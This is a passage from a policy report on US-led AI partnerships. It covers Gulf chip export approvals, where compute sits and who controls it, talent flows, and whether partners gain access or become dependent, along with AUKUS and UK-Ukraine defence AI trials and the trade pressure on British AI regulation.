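Any other Emirati company must apply to BIS, which considers its compliance record and American security interests. The two Emirati firms' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. After that, they must apply for a new approval or become "U.S. companies". The eight American firms have no such deadline.

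Saudi Arabia and the US signed a Strategic AI Partnership in November 2025. The US Commerce Department then authorised Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 received the same allowance. That month, Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia, which would need several times as many chips as Humain's first authorisation covered. Saudi Arabia was slower to enter Pax Silica. In January 2026, Helberg described talks on its membership as in the "early stages", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026).

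### Do the Gulf sites add to the world's computing power?

In the short run, these agreements mostly move computing power rather than add to it, because chips are scarce and chip factories take years to expand. Wealthy new customers may encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but those will not produce chips in time for the first phase of the campus.

The best argument that the sites add computing power is that, if companies own chips they cannot plug in, a country with spare electricity can run them. The National cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that, by 2030, data centres worldwide could need over 250 GW more than grids can supply. The UAE does not have the spare power yet. Stargate's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres used in 2025, and the full campus would use a quarter of current national consumption.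 But state-backed companies have financed a $6.1 billion solar and battery project, due in 2027, that should deliver 1 GW around the clock, and they are building a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centres. Britain had no comparable power supply ready for the Loughton project.

The Gulf sites probably have a stronger case than the British ones for being capacity that would not otherwise have been built, provided that electricity is scarcer than chips when they open. That condition is uncertain, and it may hold in 2028 even if it did not in 2026. The gas plant is the strongest sign of new capacity, since data centres would not have needed it without the campus. The campus itself more clearly needed the agreement, because American export rules restricted G42's access to the chips and the site could not have opened in its present form without Washington's approval.

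Most of this capacity seems intended for deployment. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the first phase would be enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The ambassador spoke of serving "roughly half the world's population". Training frontier models works best in one place, so splitting the remaining 4 GW among several sites would also make the campus less suitable for it.

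The agreement may do more for frontier development through the Emirati money that goes to the United States. If the UAE matches its spending at home with spending on American AI infrastructure, some of that money will pay for the sites where American companies train their models. But MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was already among the first investors in Stargate in January 2025, four months before the two governments announced their framework. No published study appears to separate the investment that the agreement caused from what Gulf funds would have put into American AI anyway.

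### Japan and South Korea

The United States signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea in late October 2025. Their AI provisions are similar to those in the US-UK deal. Neither new deal includes a chip allowance, because the United States already let both countries buy advanced chips with few restrictions.

The Korean case differs from the British one in who would own the hardware. Two days after the signing, NVIDIA announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to South Korea, over twice the British figure. The buyers were the Korean government and the Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver groups, so the chips would be Korean-owned as well as located in Korea. Since these buyers could have ordered the chips without a technology deal, the signing probably affected little beyond the timing of NVIDIA's announcement.

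| Partner | Chips | Who would own or run them | What the partner offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | No individual licences for approved buyers; 5 GW planned | G42, with American companies as partners and users | Breaks AI ties with China; matching investment in the US |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 in the first authorisation for Humain | Humain, with American partners at some sites | Security and reporting; investment in the US |
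| Japan | No allowance needed | Private buyers | $550 billion for projects in the US under a trade deal |
| South Korea | 260,000 from NVIDIA, outside the deal | Korean government and companies | $350 billion for the US under a trade deal |
| UK | 120,000 announced alongside the deal | Nscale and other operators, with American companies as the main users | No matching investment in the technology deal |

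In four of the five cases, the partner has promised to invest in the American economy, often in the same industries that the partnership is supposed to spread. The Japanese and Korean sums cover many industries besides AI, including shipbuilding and energy. They are part of tariff negotiations, so they don't count as an effect of the technology deals.

### Where the compute is, and who runs it

Public counts of AI compute predate most of these agreements, so they can serve only as a starting point. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, covers about 500 machines. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries combined. The paper estimates that its data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and some owners, particularly Chinese ones, have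 reasons not to disclose their machines. The exact shares could be well off, but the gap between the United States and any ally is too large for missing data to explain.

Counting data centres by location doesn't show who controls them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examines 775 data centre projects outside the United States. Its initial estimate is that American companies operated 48 per cent of them by investment, which the paper uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. The estimate covers operators, who are not always the owners. At Loughton, for example, Nscale would have owned the building while Microsoft used it.

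If these figures are roughly right, a new data centre in an allied country has an even chance of being run by an American company. Computing power would then be spreading geographically while American companies extended their lead in operating it. Stargate UAE will be just as hard to classify, because it has an Emirati builder, American partners, American chips and, through OpenAI, American models.

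Neither count yet includes the Gulf campuses or the Korean orders. Measuring an agreement's effect would require comparing the growth of compute in signatory countries with growth in similar countries that did not sign, after adjusting for electricity prices and wealth. No such comparison seems to exist, and it would not be very precise with so few countries in either group.

### How a data centre abroad can increase American control

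The US can exert some control over a foreign data centre through its chips, its operator and the models it runs. US export rules cover the first sale of the chips, any later resale to a third country and any transfer to a new owner within the same country. An American operator has to obey American orders about its customers even if the data centre is in Abu Dhabi or Essex. Developers can also cut off access to their models remotely, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

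BIS went further in November 2026. Under its new rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule therefore gives the United States a say in whom foreign data centres may serve.

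The same rule required licences for chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS feared that buyers there might divert them. It exempts buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company, as long as the exporter reports the sale. So Microsoft can equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean competitor needs one. The exemption does more to concentrate control than anything in the Pax Silica texts, because it gives anyone who wants a data centre in Singapore a reason to choose an American company to run it.

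BIS filed the rule at an awkward time for the alliance, the day after Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The rule took effect on the 19th. Israel also signed the declaration, which the head of its National AI Directorate, Erez Askal, had welcomed as an example of "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. But the rule also limits whose chip designs factories may produce without a licence, and Israeli designers cannot get the easier form of authorisation. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight expected them to face immediate disruption unless they already had a separate approval.

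Whether a foreign data centre increases American control depends on what would have been built instead. It reduces control compared with keeping the same chips in the United States, because a host government can tax a data centre, regulate it, cut its electricity or, in the extreme, seize it. In the UAE, the state also plans the power supply, and Iranian missiles can reach the building. But a foreign data centre with American chips gives the United States considerably more control than a local company running local or Chinese hardware. This second comparison fits the UAE better, because it had AI ties with China and gave them up as part of the deal. The first is closer for Britain or Japan, since neither was likely to build on Chinese chips.

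The United States also has less control over chips already installed than over new ones. If it refuses to license the next shipment, a data centre can still run for several years on the chips it has. But chips improve so quickly that a frontier company relying on old ones would fall behind long before they wore out.

### Talent

The agreements contain little about talent. The British deal has no published target for its staff exchanges or joint research programmes and brings no new money for them. Pax Silica has no scheme to let skilled workers move between members. The Atlantic Council recommends one, along with mutual recognition of qualifications, and warns that the supply-chain plans will stall without enough clean-room engineers, power-plant operators and specialists in semiconductor materials. These workers build and run the hardware, and most are not AI researchers. The Stanford training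 scheme is about curricula, and the 100,000 jobs Philippine officials expect from the Luzon hub would be industrial.

American visa policy has meanwhile made it harder for researchers to move. On 19 September 2025, the day after he signed the technology deal with Britain, President Trump ordered a $100,000 payment for new applications for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. The order was to last a year unless extended, and it made no general exception for allies. For a researcher in London or Seoul who wanted to join an American laboratory, the payment probably mattered more than any clause on scientific cooperation. Large AI companies can afford it for people they badly want, but universities and start-ups often can't, so it may have steered the foreign researchers who still came towards the richest firms.

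Joint research funding usually pays people to collaborate from where they already are. This can spread knowledge, but it does little to change which country employs the best researchers.

The available figures on where AI researchers work are too old to show the effects of any of these agreements. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), by the think tank MacroPolo, examined researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. In 2022, 42 per cent worked in the United States, down from 59 per cent in 2019, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 per cent. The American share was therefore falling before any of the partnerships existed, because China's was growing. The sample also misses people at companies that have stopped publishing, including much of the staff at frontier developers.

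Counting researchers by country has the same weakness as counting chips by country. When OpenAI opens a research hub in London, British residents gain frontier AI jobs without emigrating and Britain's count goes up, but the models they help build belong to an American company. Britain still benefits from taxes, training and the chance that some of these researchers later start their own firms. Nobody appears to have measured flows of AI researchers between the United States and its partners before and after an agreement, so any claim that the agreements caused or prevented a brain drain is a guess.

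### Do partners gain access or become dependent?

The UAE offers the strongest evidence that an agreement can win access to chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce, put the UAE, India and Singapore in a second tier of countries with limited access to chips. Eighteen months later, the UAE was in the most favourable export group, chips were arriving, and its government was approved to receive more. The UAE also expects faster American approval for its investments. The National reported that Saeed Al Hajeri, the minister who signed Pax Silica, said membership brought "seats on the table" as well as technology that many countries do not have.

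Pax Silica probably contributed little to this. BIS justified the July rule by citing the US-UAE military partnership, Emirati support for American operations, and the UAE's promises to prevent the diversion of technology. The AI framework of May 2025 was one reason among several. The UAE also brought money and energy that few other partners can match, so its success is weak evidence of what Costa Rica or Greece could get by signing the same declaration.

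Some partners have bargaining power because the United States needs what they make. American companies cannot build frontier chips without Dutch machines, and they rely heavily on Korean memory and Japanese materials. In principle, a coalition of these countries could ask for guaranteed access to chips and models in exchange. But Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which Washington has a separate bilateral agreement with each partner. He sees this as a source of flexibility, though the flexibility mainly benefits the United States. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's bargaining power suffers because it has no cohesive industrial policy for semiconductors, despite being home to ASML. The EU's signature in June could help if its members negotiate together, but several of them have also signed separately.

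The argument that these agreements create dependence rests on what happened to Singapore. It was a founding member and signed every major text, but still lost licence-free access to chips within days of the latest one. Despite its membership, Singapore's companies did not get the treatment that American companies received there. The UAE's two approved firms are in a better position, but only until April 2027.

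India shows how a partner can try to limit the risk. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) welcomed the declaration because it seemed to reverse India's second-tier status, but warned that Washington needed to assure partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had adopted. The declaration contains no such assurance. India's processing power comes from NVIDIA and Google chips, and Bhandari expects the country to keep hedging against a crippling dependence on the United States. The UAE has chosen the opposite course, and its ambassador said in May, "We are not hedging."

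Partners can't easily hedge against dependence on the United States because the alternatives are poor. Bhandari notes that American controls have left Chinese chip companies short of manufacturing equipment, and that they have little left to export after meeting demand at home. A partner that turned down American terms would usually have less computing power for several years. That makes dependence easier to accept and weakens the partner's position in any negotiation. The American export programme reflects this imbalance. Pax Silica members can get help buying American AI packages, but their own companies appear to be ineligible to join the consortia that sell them, according to the Atlantic Council.

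There is good evidence that a few partners gain access to computing power, but little evidence that they gain lasting bargaining power. A partner's position is strongest before it has built anything, when the United States still wants it to invest, sign an agreement or break with China. Once the data centre is running, the partner needs new chips every few years, and the United States already has much of what it asked for. The UAE may be rich enough to escape this pattern, and the decision on G42's approval in April 2027 will be the first real test of whether it has.

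## Do the partnerships bring AI into military and government use sooner?

By December 2026 the defence partnerships had led to several joint trials but had put very little AI into service. The quickest project, a torpedo launch from an uncrewed submarine, took seven months and was only a test. The British-Ukrainian agreement has come closest to producing a system in daily use, but the two countries had probably started that work before they signed.

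### Where an agreement can save time

Before a military AI system can go from prototype to use, developers need data to train it, engineers have to fit it to existing equipment, the armed forces have to test it, officials have to check that it is safe, and someone has to fund it. If the parts come from more than one country, the exporters may also need licences.

Shared data saves the time a country would spend collecting and labelling its own. In a report on defence AI published around the start of 2025, the Commons Defence Committee found that contractors and allies hold a lot of the data Britain could use for training, and that only people with security clearance can label the sensitive parts.

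In a joint trial, a country doesn't have to build everything the test requires. A navy with a suitable torpedo but no suitable drone can borrow a partner's drone. The partners can also discover that their equipment is incompatible before either has ordered it in bulk.

Common technical standards prevent expensive rebuilding later. Neil Morphett, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, told the committee that Britain had a history of developing its own platforms and then adopting its allies' standards anyway. A British general gave the example of a shared AI framework for the P-8 patrol aircraft, which all three AUKUS countries fly. Common standards also let a company sell one product to all three countries' armed forces.

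Allies that accept each other's test results don't have to repeat the tests. The Royal Navy, for example, could accept American results for a navigation system and check only what is different about its own ships. This is the least developed of the methods. Britain and Ukraine's declaration lists "joint assurance", which means gathering evidence together that a system works safely, but neither country promises to accept the other's results.

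Easier export licensing removes the wait for a government's permission. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military equipment and the technical data and software that go with it, so an engineer may need approval to send a design file to a colleague abroad.

How much time the partnerships save depends on how long the other stages take and whether the stages overlap. In an invented example, a system needs six months each for data, trials and licences, and 30 months for procurement. If these stages follow one another, an agreement that halves the first three saves nine months out of 48. But if the trials and licensing take place during procurement, the whole process takes 36 months and the agreement saves only three.

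### The US-UK partnership so far

The AI and autonomy partnership of September 2026 connects the UK's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID) with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. 10 Downing Street promised that the partnership would deliver shared systems faster and help protect Britain's critical infrastructure "from sea lanes to air space", detect threats and deter adversaries.

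Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) noted that the governments had announced no detailed timetable, spending commitment or list of projects for the partnership. Stan's *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the United Nations that "we are developing" the partnership and gave no further detail.

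TF RAID got its budget before the partnership existed. The UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* gives the figure as £100 million, from the Defence Investment Plan. Ministers announced the taskforce in June 2026, and it reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff. It works on intelligence and decision-making, the electromagnetic environment, military planning, and autonomous systems. Companies can send it ideas through an "Industry Front Door", but this is not a procurement process and does not by itself lead to a contract.

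American and British defence laboratories had also cooperated on AI for years. ITPro's *UK and US defence labs collaborate on mission-ready AI tech* describes an earlier four-year agreement under which they built a common platform for sharing data and algorithms, meant for rapid testing and deployment. According to the UK government, the two countries and Canada signed another research agreement in September 2024, partly to avoid duplicating each other's work. Any results from the new partnership may therefore come as much from this older work as from the 2026 announcement.

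In early December 2026 each government was still moving on its own. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced that Arondite, a British company, would help the Ministry of Defence integrate AI as part of TF RAID's efforts. The money comes from a £180 million British programme, and Arondite will do all the development in the UK. On the same day, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on American plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Neither project appears to depend on the partnership. But the partnership was only ten weeks old, so the lack of a joint product is weak evidence that it will fail.

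### AUKUS: trials without fielding

AUKUS is the defence pact that Australia, the UK and the US announced in 2021. Its first part, Pillar 1, covers nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar 2 covers other advanced technology, including AI and autonomy. Pillar 2 has a much longer record than the new US-UK partnership, so it is better evidence of what such agreements achieve.

| Date | What the partners tried | What followed |
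|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | A "collaborative swarm" of British, Australian and American equipment, using AI | More trials |
| Announced August 2024 | Drones from all three countries finding ground targets together, with a human operator | Adoption promised "once proven" |
| 2025 | Remote control of the British underwater drone Excalibur from Australia, about 10,000 miles away | Further work with Excalibur |
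| September 2026 | Launch of an American torpedo from Excalibur | A follow-on American project, CUTLASS |

In the 2024 trial, several drones from each country flew in the same airspace. According to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, a joint AI team retrained the software and loaded it onto the drones. This could save a lot of work, since one team can update three countries' equipment when the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage.

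But the armed forces had not turned such trials into equipment they used regularly. In December 2025, at the last evidence session of the Defence Committee's inquiry into AUKUS, Air Marshal Tim Jones told MPs, "We are not scaling these things yet." UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs* reported that the government could not identify any capability it had fielded at scale. Luke Pollard, then the minister responsible, had accepted advice to narrow Pillar 2 to a few "signature" projects, but could not say when he would announce them. One MP said companies were spending money on guesses about what the three governments wanted.

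In its *8th Report* (2026), published that April, the Defence Committee called progress on Pillar 2 "inadequate" and said the pillar was "rapidly losing credibility". It wanted the partners to agree on priority programmes and to postpone admitting more countries until they had tangible results. Experts had told the committee in September 2025 that Pillar 2 lacked clear measures of success, so a government would have had trouble showing that it was working.

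The torpedo launch came five months after the report and is the best evidence that the committee was too pessimistic. The navies approved the project, Broadsword, in February 2026 and launched the torpedo on 13 September at a British test range in Scotland, according to TechRadar's *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel*. Excalibur has no torpedo tubes, so engineers attached the 3,700-pound weapon under its hull and connected the mechanical, electrical and software systems. Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI told AFP that the launch showed uncrewed systems could do more than surveillance, according to Gulf News' *US torpedo test-fired from UK sea drone for first time*.

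Seven months is quick for two navies, but they fired an exercise torpedo (Szondy, 2026, *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch*), and the project mainly tested whether the equipment fitted together. It provides little evidence about AI that selects targets or makes decisions, which is harder to test.

Fred Thomas, a Labour MP, had objected in the December session that recent AUKUS exercises used platforms the countries had developed separately, not jointly as first intended. He was right about the original intention, but Broadsword was probably quick because both halves already existed. Allies may move faster by connecting what they have than by designing something new together.

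### Did easier licensing help?

In August 2024 the AUKUS partners reduced the licence requirements, including some ITAR restrictions, for many defence products that move between them. This could save time on every later project.

The evidence since then is disappointing. A year later, the experts told the Defence Committee that ITAR was still among the main barriers, along with visas and security clearance. In its response to the committee's *Call for Evidence*, the research institute RAND Europe raised legal questions about how the governments were implementing the export rules. In April 2026 the committee said that British companies, especially small ones, needed to make more use of the reforms. There seem to be no published figures on how many firms have used the reforms or how many days they saved by doing so.

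The torpedo launch doesn't show whether the reforms help, because they may have made no difference to it. The two navies led the project, and governments have their own channels for transferring weapons to each other. The reforms should matter more to small software companies that can't afford an export lawyer, but those companies apparently use them least.

Product licences also don't help people move between partner countries. The engineering firm Mott MacDonald told the committee that specialists who go to support an AUKUS partner can lose their British security clearance and have to reapply when they return. The committee asked for a plan within six months to let clearances carry over, and suggested an AUKUS visa.

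### What Ukraine offers

Britain's agreement with Ukraine, signed in Kyiv on 24 August 2026, names specific companies and covers the Avengers AI Labs database. Britain became the first foreign partner with access to the database, according to 10 Downing Street's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Thousands of ordinary and infrared cameras on the battlefield supply it with images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Developers use these images, which Britain could not collect in peacetime, to train AI models.

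In return, Britain offers Ukraine the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies. In their declaration, the two governments also say they will develop models together, set up secure routes for sharing data and compute, and begin with pilots. Three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are taking part in pilot projects. One turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that uses AI to detect intruders, and was about to start at a British defence site when the leaders signed. In another, the countries will explore low-power chips for drones and robots.

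Of the projects in these defence partnerships, the fibre-optic one is the closest to everyday use. But, like Google's Hertfordshire data centre, it was too far along when the agreement was signed for the agreement to have contributed much. The declaration gives priority to "practical cooperation already underway". It's also unclear how much the project benefited from the Avengers database, since pictures of tanks would not teach a system to recognise footsteps near a buried cable. The government says the project uses Ukrainian data, but does not say which data.

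Britain more plausibly owes its access to the database to the partnership, because Ukraine had given no other country access and could have kept refusing. The database's value will depend on how similar Britain's future battles are to Ukraine's. A model that recognises Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may do badly at sea, or with the cameras on a British drone, so developers will still have to collect some data of their own.

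*The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that neither country had indicated what funding, if any, was behind the agreement. The US-UK partnership has the same weakness. However, Ukraine contributed something scarce at the start, while the US and UK have so far contributed two existing offices.

### Delays that allies can't remove

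Many of Britain's delays have domestic causes. The Ministry of Defence missed its 2022 target for setting up Secret-level cloud computing, which developers need to train models on classified material. Faculty, a British AI company, told the Defence Committee that getting a small company's computers certified as secure was "a key blocker" even for moderately sensitive data. An agreement with Washington or Kyiv provides more of this data, but a company without certification still isn't allowed to open it.

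Procurement is another domestic problem. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Britain needs a larger market of trusted suppliers and assurance firms so that the armed forces can buy and maintain AI at the speed operations require. TF RAID, which Britain could have created without any ally, may help because its leaders answer to the head of the armed forces and can move quickly.

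Allied ties might help with the infrastructure itself. Shortly before President Trump's state visit in September 2025, the UK government's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened* announced a £400 million investment and a Google Cloud partnership for sharing classified information with the United States. If this works, it would remove a more serious delay than most of the trials have. It would also make Britain more reliant on an American company, a concern that *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026) also raised about the newer partnership.

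There is less evidence about civilian government use. The "full stack" export clause in the US-UK technology deal could bring more American AI into British government departments, but no public figures seem to show that it has. OpenAI paused Stargate UK before it could serve any public bodies. The clearest recent step is a domestic contract for Doubleword, a British company that won funding alongside Arondite to make the state's AI computing cheaper.

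### Does military demand feed back into frontier AI?

Most of the AI in these trials is narrow, meaning developers train it for one job, such as picking out a tank in a camera image. It has to run on a small chip inside a drone that may lose its radio link. A frontier model needs a data centre and is better suited to reading intelligence reports or drafting plans. TF RAID works on both tasks, so it may well become a customer for frontier models. In its report on defence AI, the Defence Committee advised the Ministry of Defence to check whether it had adequate access to such models.

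Military customers could speed up frontier development by paying for it, but the sums are small. TF RAID's £100 million is about $137 million, or 0.02 per cent of the $725 billion that four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Adding the £180 million procurement programme, the £400 million investment and a £2 billion AI laboratory for the British Army brings the total to about $3.7 billion, or 0.5 per cent. Even that figure assumes that Britain spends all the money in one year and only on frontier developers, when most of it will probably go to other companies and ordinary equipment.

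American military demand is larger. In 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is still only about 0.1 per cent of the same investment figure, and the office awarded the contracts before its partnership with Britain existed.

Data and hardware from the defence projects would not help much either. Labelled pictures of artillery are valuable for a targeting system but add little to a model that learns from a large part of the internet. Developers do not train frontier models on chips that save power on a drone. The companies in the British procurement programme also keep the intellectual property they create, so what they learn does not automatically reach an American laboratory.

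A political effect on the pace of frontier AI is more plausible than a financial one. Once an army plans its operations with a company's model, its government has a reason to protect that company from rules or power shortages that would delay the next version. This protection could speed up development far more than the contracts would, but its effect would be hard to measure and only partly due to the allied agreements.

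### Speed, testing and responsibility

The case for fielding military AI faster is strongest where people are already fighting. If an enemy changes its drones every few weeks, software that takes three years to approve will be useless when it arrives, and soldiers may die because of the wait. Slow approval also doesn't guarantee good testing, since much of the time is spent on paperwork and waiting for clearances. An agreement can remove those delays without changing the safety checks.

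Some ways of saving time do affect the checks. When the AUKUS team retrained its AI and put it back on the drones, tests of the old version no longer fully applied to the new one. A model that has learned to recognise a new vehicle may get worse at telling one it learned earlier from a civilian lorry. Engineers can reduce this risk by limiting where the system may operate and by running a fixed set of tests after every update, although those tests only catch mistakes that somebody expected.

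Accepting an ally's tests has a similar drawback. A system that passed its tests in the American desert may fail in North Atlantic fog, and a country under pressure to field equipment may accept results that its own testers would have questioned. But two countries that share their failures as well as their successes will probably find more faults than one would alone. Accepting each other's tests is therefore safer if each country keeps the right to repeat them.

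Responsibility becomes harder to assign when several countries build a system together. If a British company trains a model on Ukrainian data, an American drone carries it, and an Australian operator approves a strike on the wrong building, each contributor can blame another. The usual reply is that the commander who ordered the strike and the state that carried it out remain responsible under the laws of war, whoever wrote the software. The AUKUS partners say they ensure "context-appropriate meaningful human control", and in the 2024 trial a human operator was in charge of the drones.

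That reply works only if the operator has enough time and information to disagree with the machine. One stated aim of the 2024 trial was to identify targets faster, and an operator with a few seconds to confirm each one can start approving them out of habit. The reply also leaves open who should have refused to field a faulty system. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledged in its 2022 AI strategy that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". TF RAID's direct line to the Chief of the Defence Staff makes it clearer who is responsible for fielding AI quickly, but the governments have not said who could stop a joint US-UK system that was not ready.

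The first Ukrainian pilot raises a different concern, because the British government says it will protect bases from "protestors" as well as hostile actors. Novara Media's *Burnham to Use Ukrainian Military Tech to ‘Protect UK Bases From Protesters’* focuses on this. A cable that detects someone near a fence is much less dangerous than an armed drone, and bases already have guards and cameras. But the government also suggests using the technology at airports, prisons and railways, where most of the people it detects would be civilians, and military testing would not show whether that use is acceptable.

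## Do the trade terms attached to them weaken AI rules?

There is no public sign that Britain has repealed an AI rule in return for better trade terms. The trade talks have probably given ministers another reason to keep postponing a law on frontier AI, but the evidence for this is circumstantial.

Trade terms could weaken AI rules if a larger partner makes investment and lower tariffs depend on how a government regulates the partner's companies. To get the deal, the government might drop, soften or postpone rules that would have slowed the release of AI products. US Senator Elizabeth Warren similarly accused AI firms in July 2026 of turning contested regulatory questions into trade concessions that avoid public scrutiny, according to *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight* (Stanciuc, 2026).

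This argument fails if the larger partner wants something unrelated to AI, if the smaller one refuses, or if the rule would not have slowed anything. It also fails if the government no longer wanted the rule anyway and used the trade talks as an excuse to drop it.

### What Washington asked for

| American demand | Is it about AI? | What Britain had done by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier entry for farm products | No | Admitted more beef and ethanol under the May 2025 deal |
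| Fewer barriers for cars, medicines and steel | No | Agreed to pay more for new medicines |
| An end to the Digital Services Tax | No | Kept the tax but offered to discuss it |
| Looser online safety rules | Mostly not | Kept the Online Safety Act |
| "Pro-innovation" AI policy | Yes | Signed a non-binding clause; passed no frontier AI law |

Kirkwood attributes the breakdown of the technology deal to disputes over farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* adds American complaints about barriers to trade in cars, pharmaceuticals and steel. Neither account mentions a US request that Britain drop or weaken an AI law.

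The Digital Services Tax is a 2 per cent tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raised £808 million in 2024–25, according to Common Dreams' *Despite 'Big Tariff' Threat From Trump, UK Urged to 'Raise, Not Abolish'*. That is about 0.15 per cent of what the four largest American technology investors planned to spend in 2026, so abolishing the tax would hardly change the budget for frontier AI.

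Britain agreed in 2021 to replace the tax with a global system, which other countries' objections have delayed. Kirkwood writes that Keir Starmer's government almost cut the tax in exchange for lower tariffs. In April 2026 President Trump threatened a "big tariff" unless Britain dropped the tax, and Starmer's office said its position was unchanged. In August his successor, Andy Burnham, offered to discuss the tax, though reportedly only with the aim of replacing it once a global solution exists. The tax was still in place in late October.

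Project DISCO, an American technology-industry site, lists Canada, India, Pakistan and New Zealand as countries that abandoned similar taxes or proposals for them. Canada is the clearest case of trade pressure working, because it dropped its tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Britain therefore had reason to take the threat seriously, but it still kept its tax.

It also kept its online safety rules, which require platforms to protect users from harmful content. While Starmer was negotiating over tariffs in 2025, he acknowledged to Parliament that a review of the rules was on the table, according to MS NOW's *U.K. prime minister says online content moderation could be part of trade*. By late 2026 ministers were also considering restricting social media use by under-16s.

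Britain conceded more on goods. It admitted more American beef and ethanol, and in December 2025 it agreed that the health service would pay more for new medicines in return for relief from American tariffs on British drug exports. In November 2026, however, Britain concluded an agreement with the EU on food and plant health, which techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* describes. That agreement has made it harder for Britain to accept American food standards.

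Observers disagree about how much Britain conceded on technology. The Centre for European Reform (2025), a think tank, wrote that Britain appeared to have conceded to many of Washington's demands, citing its well-publicised decisions not to follow EU approaches. Americans for Tax Reform's *US-UK trade deal disappoints* complains that the May 2025 deal left Britain's digital tax and its competition rules for large platforms untouched. Both can be right, since the American group was looking at existing rules and the think tank at rules Britain had decided not to write. If trade pressure has weakened British AI regulation, the effect should therefore show up in laws that never reached Parliament.

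### Could a trade agreement block mandatory testing?

The US makes vaguer requests about AI itself than about tax. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the technology deal's "pro-innovation" clause could shape British regulation. But the memorandum requires no specific change in the law, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) also notes, so the clause can affect regulation only by influencing what ministers choose to propose.

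A legal constraint is more likely to come from the digital trade agreement that the two governments were negotiating in late 2026. That October the Trade Justice Movement, a British campaign coalition, published *The Price of the Deal*, a study of how American-style digital trade rules could affect six areas of British technology policy. *New analysis shows the UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation*, by the Australian campaign group AFTINET, summarises the main findings. One of the study's concerns is that all recent American trade agreements protect source code and algorithms, which makes it harder for regulators to require safety tests, independent audits or information about how an AI system operates.

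Under these clauses, governments promise not to require companies to hand over or give access to source code. An Oxford policy brief, *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), warns against settling on trade rules that could restrict effective regulation, because nobody yet knows what a good audit of a complex AI system will involve or how much developers will have to disclose.

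Source-code clauses usually have exceptions. Under the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a regulator can still demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection. That would allow an inquiry after an accident, but might not allow routine checks on every new model. Even without an exception, testers could give a model tasks and watch what it does, because that requires access to the model but not to its code. A source-code clause would be a bigger problem for an audit of how a developer trained a model or built its safeguards.

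The study is a forecast based on other American agreements, because the British text was still being negotiated, and the people who wrote it campaign against this kind of deal. But the risk to audits is real enough that ministers should be able to say whether they will ask for an exemption for AI testing. The government does not seem to have responded publicly to the study.

### The frontier AI law that Britain keeps postponing

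In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After winning the election, it repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, but did not name a bill.

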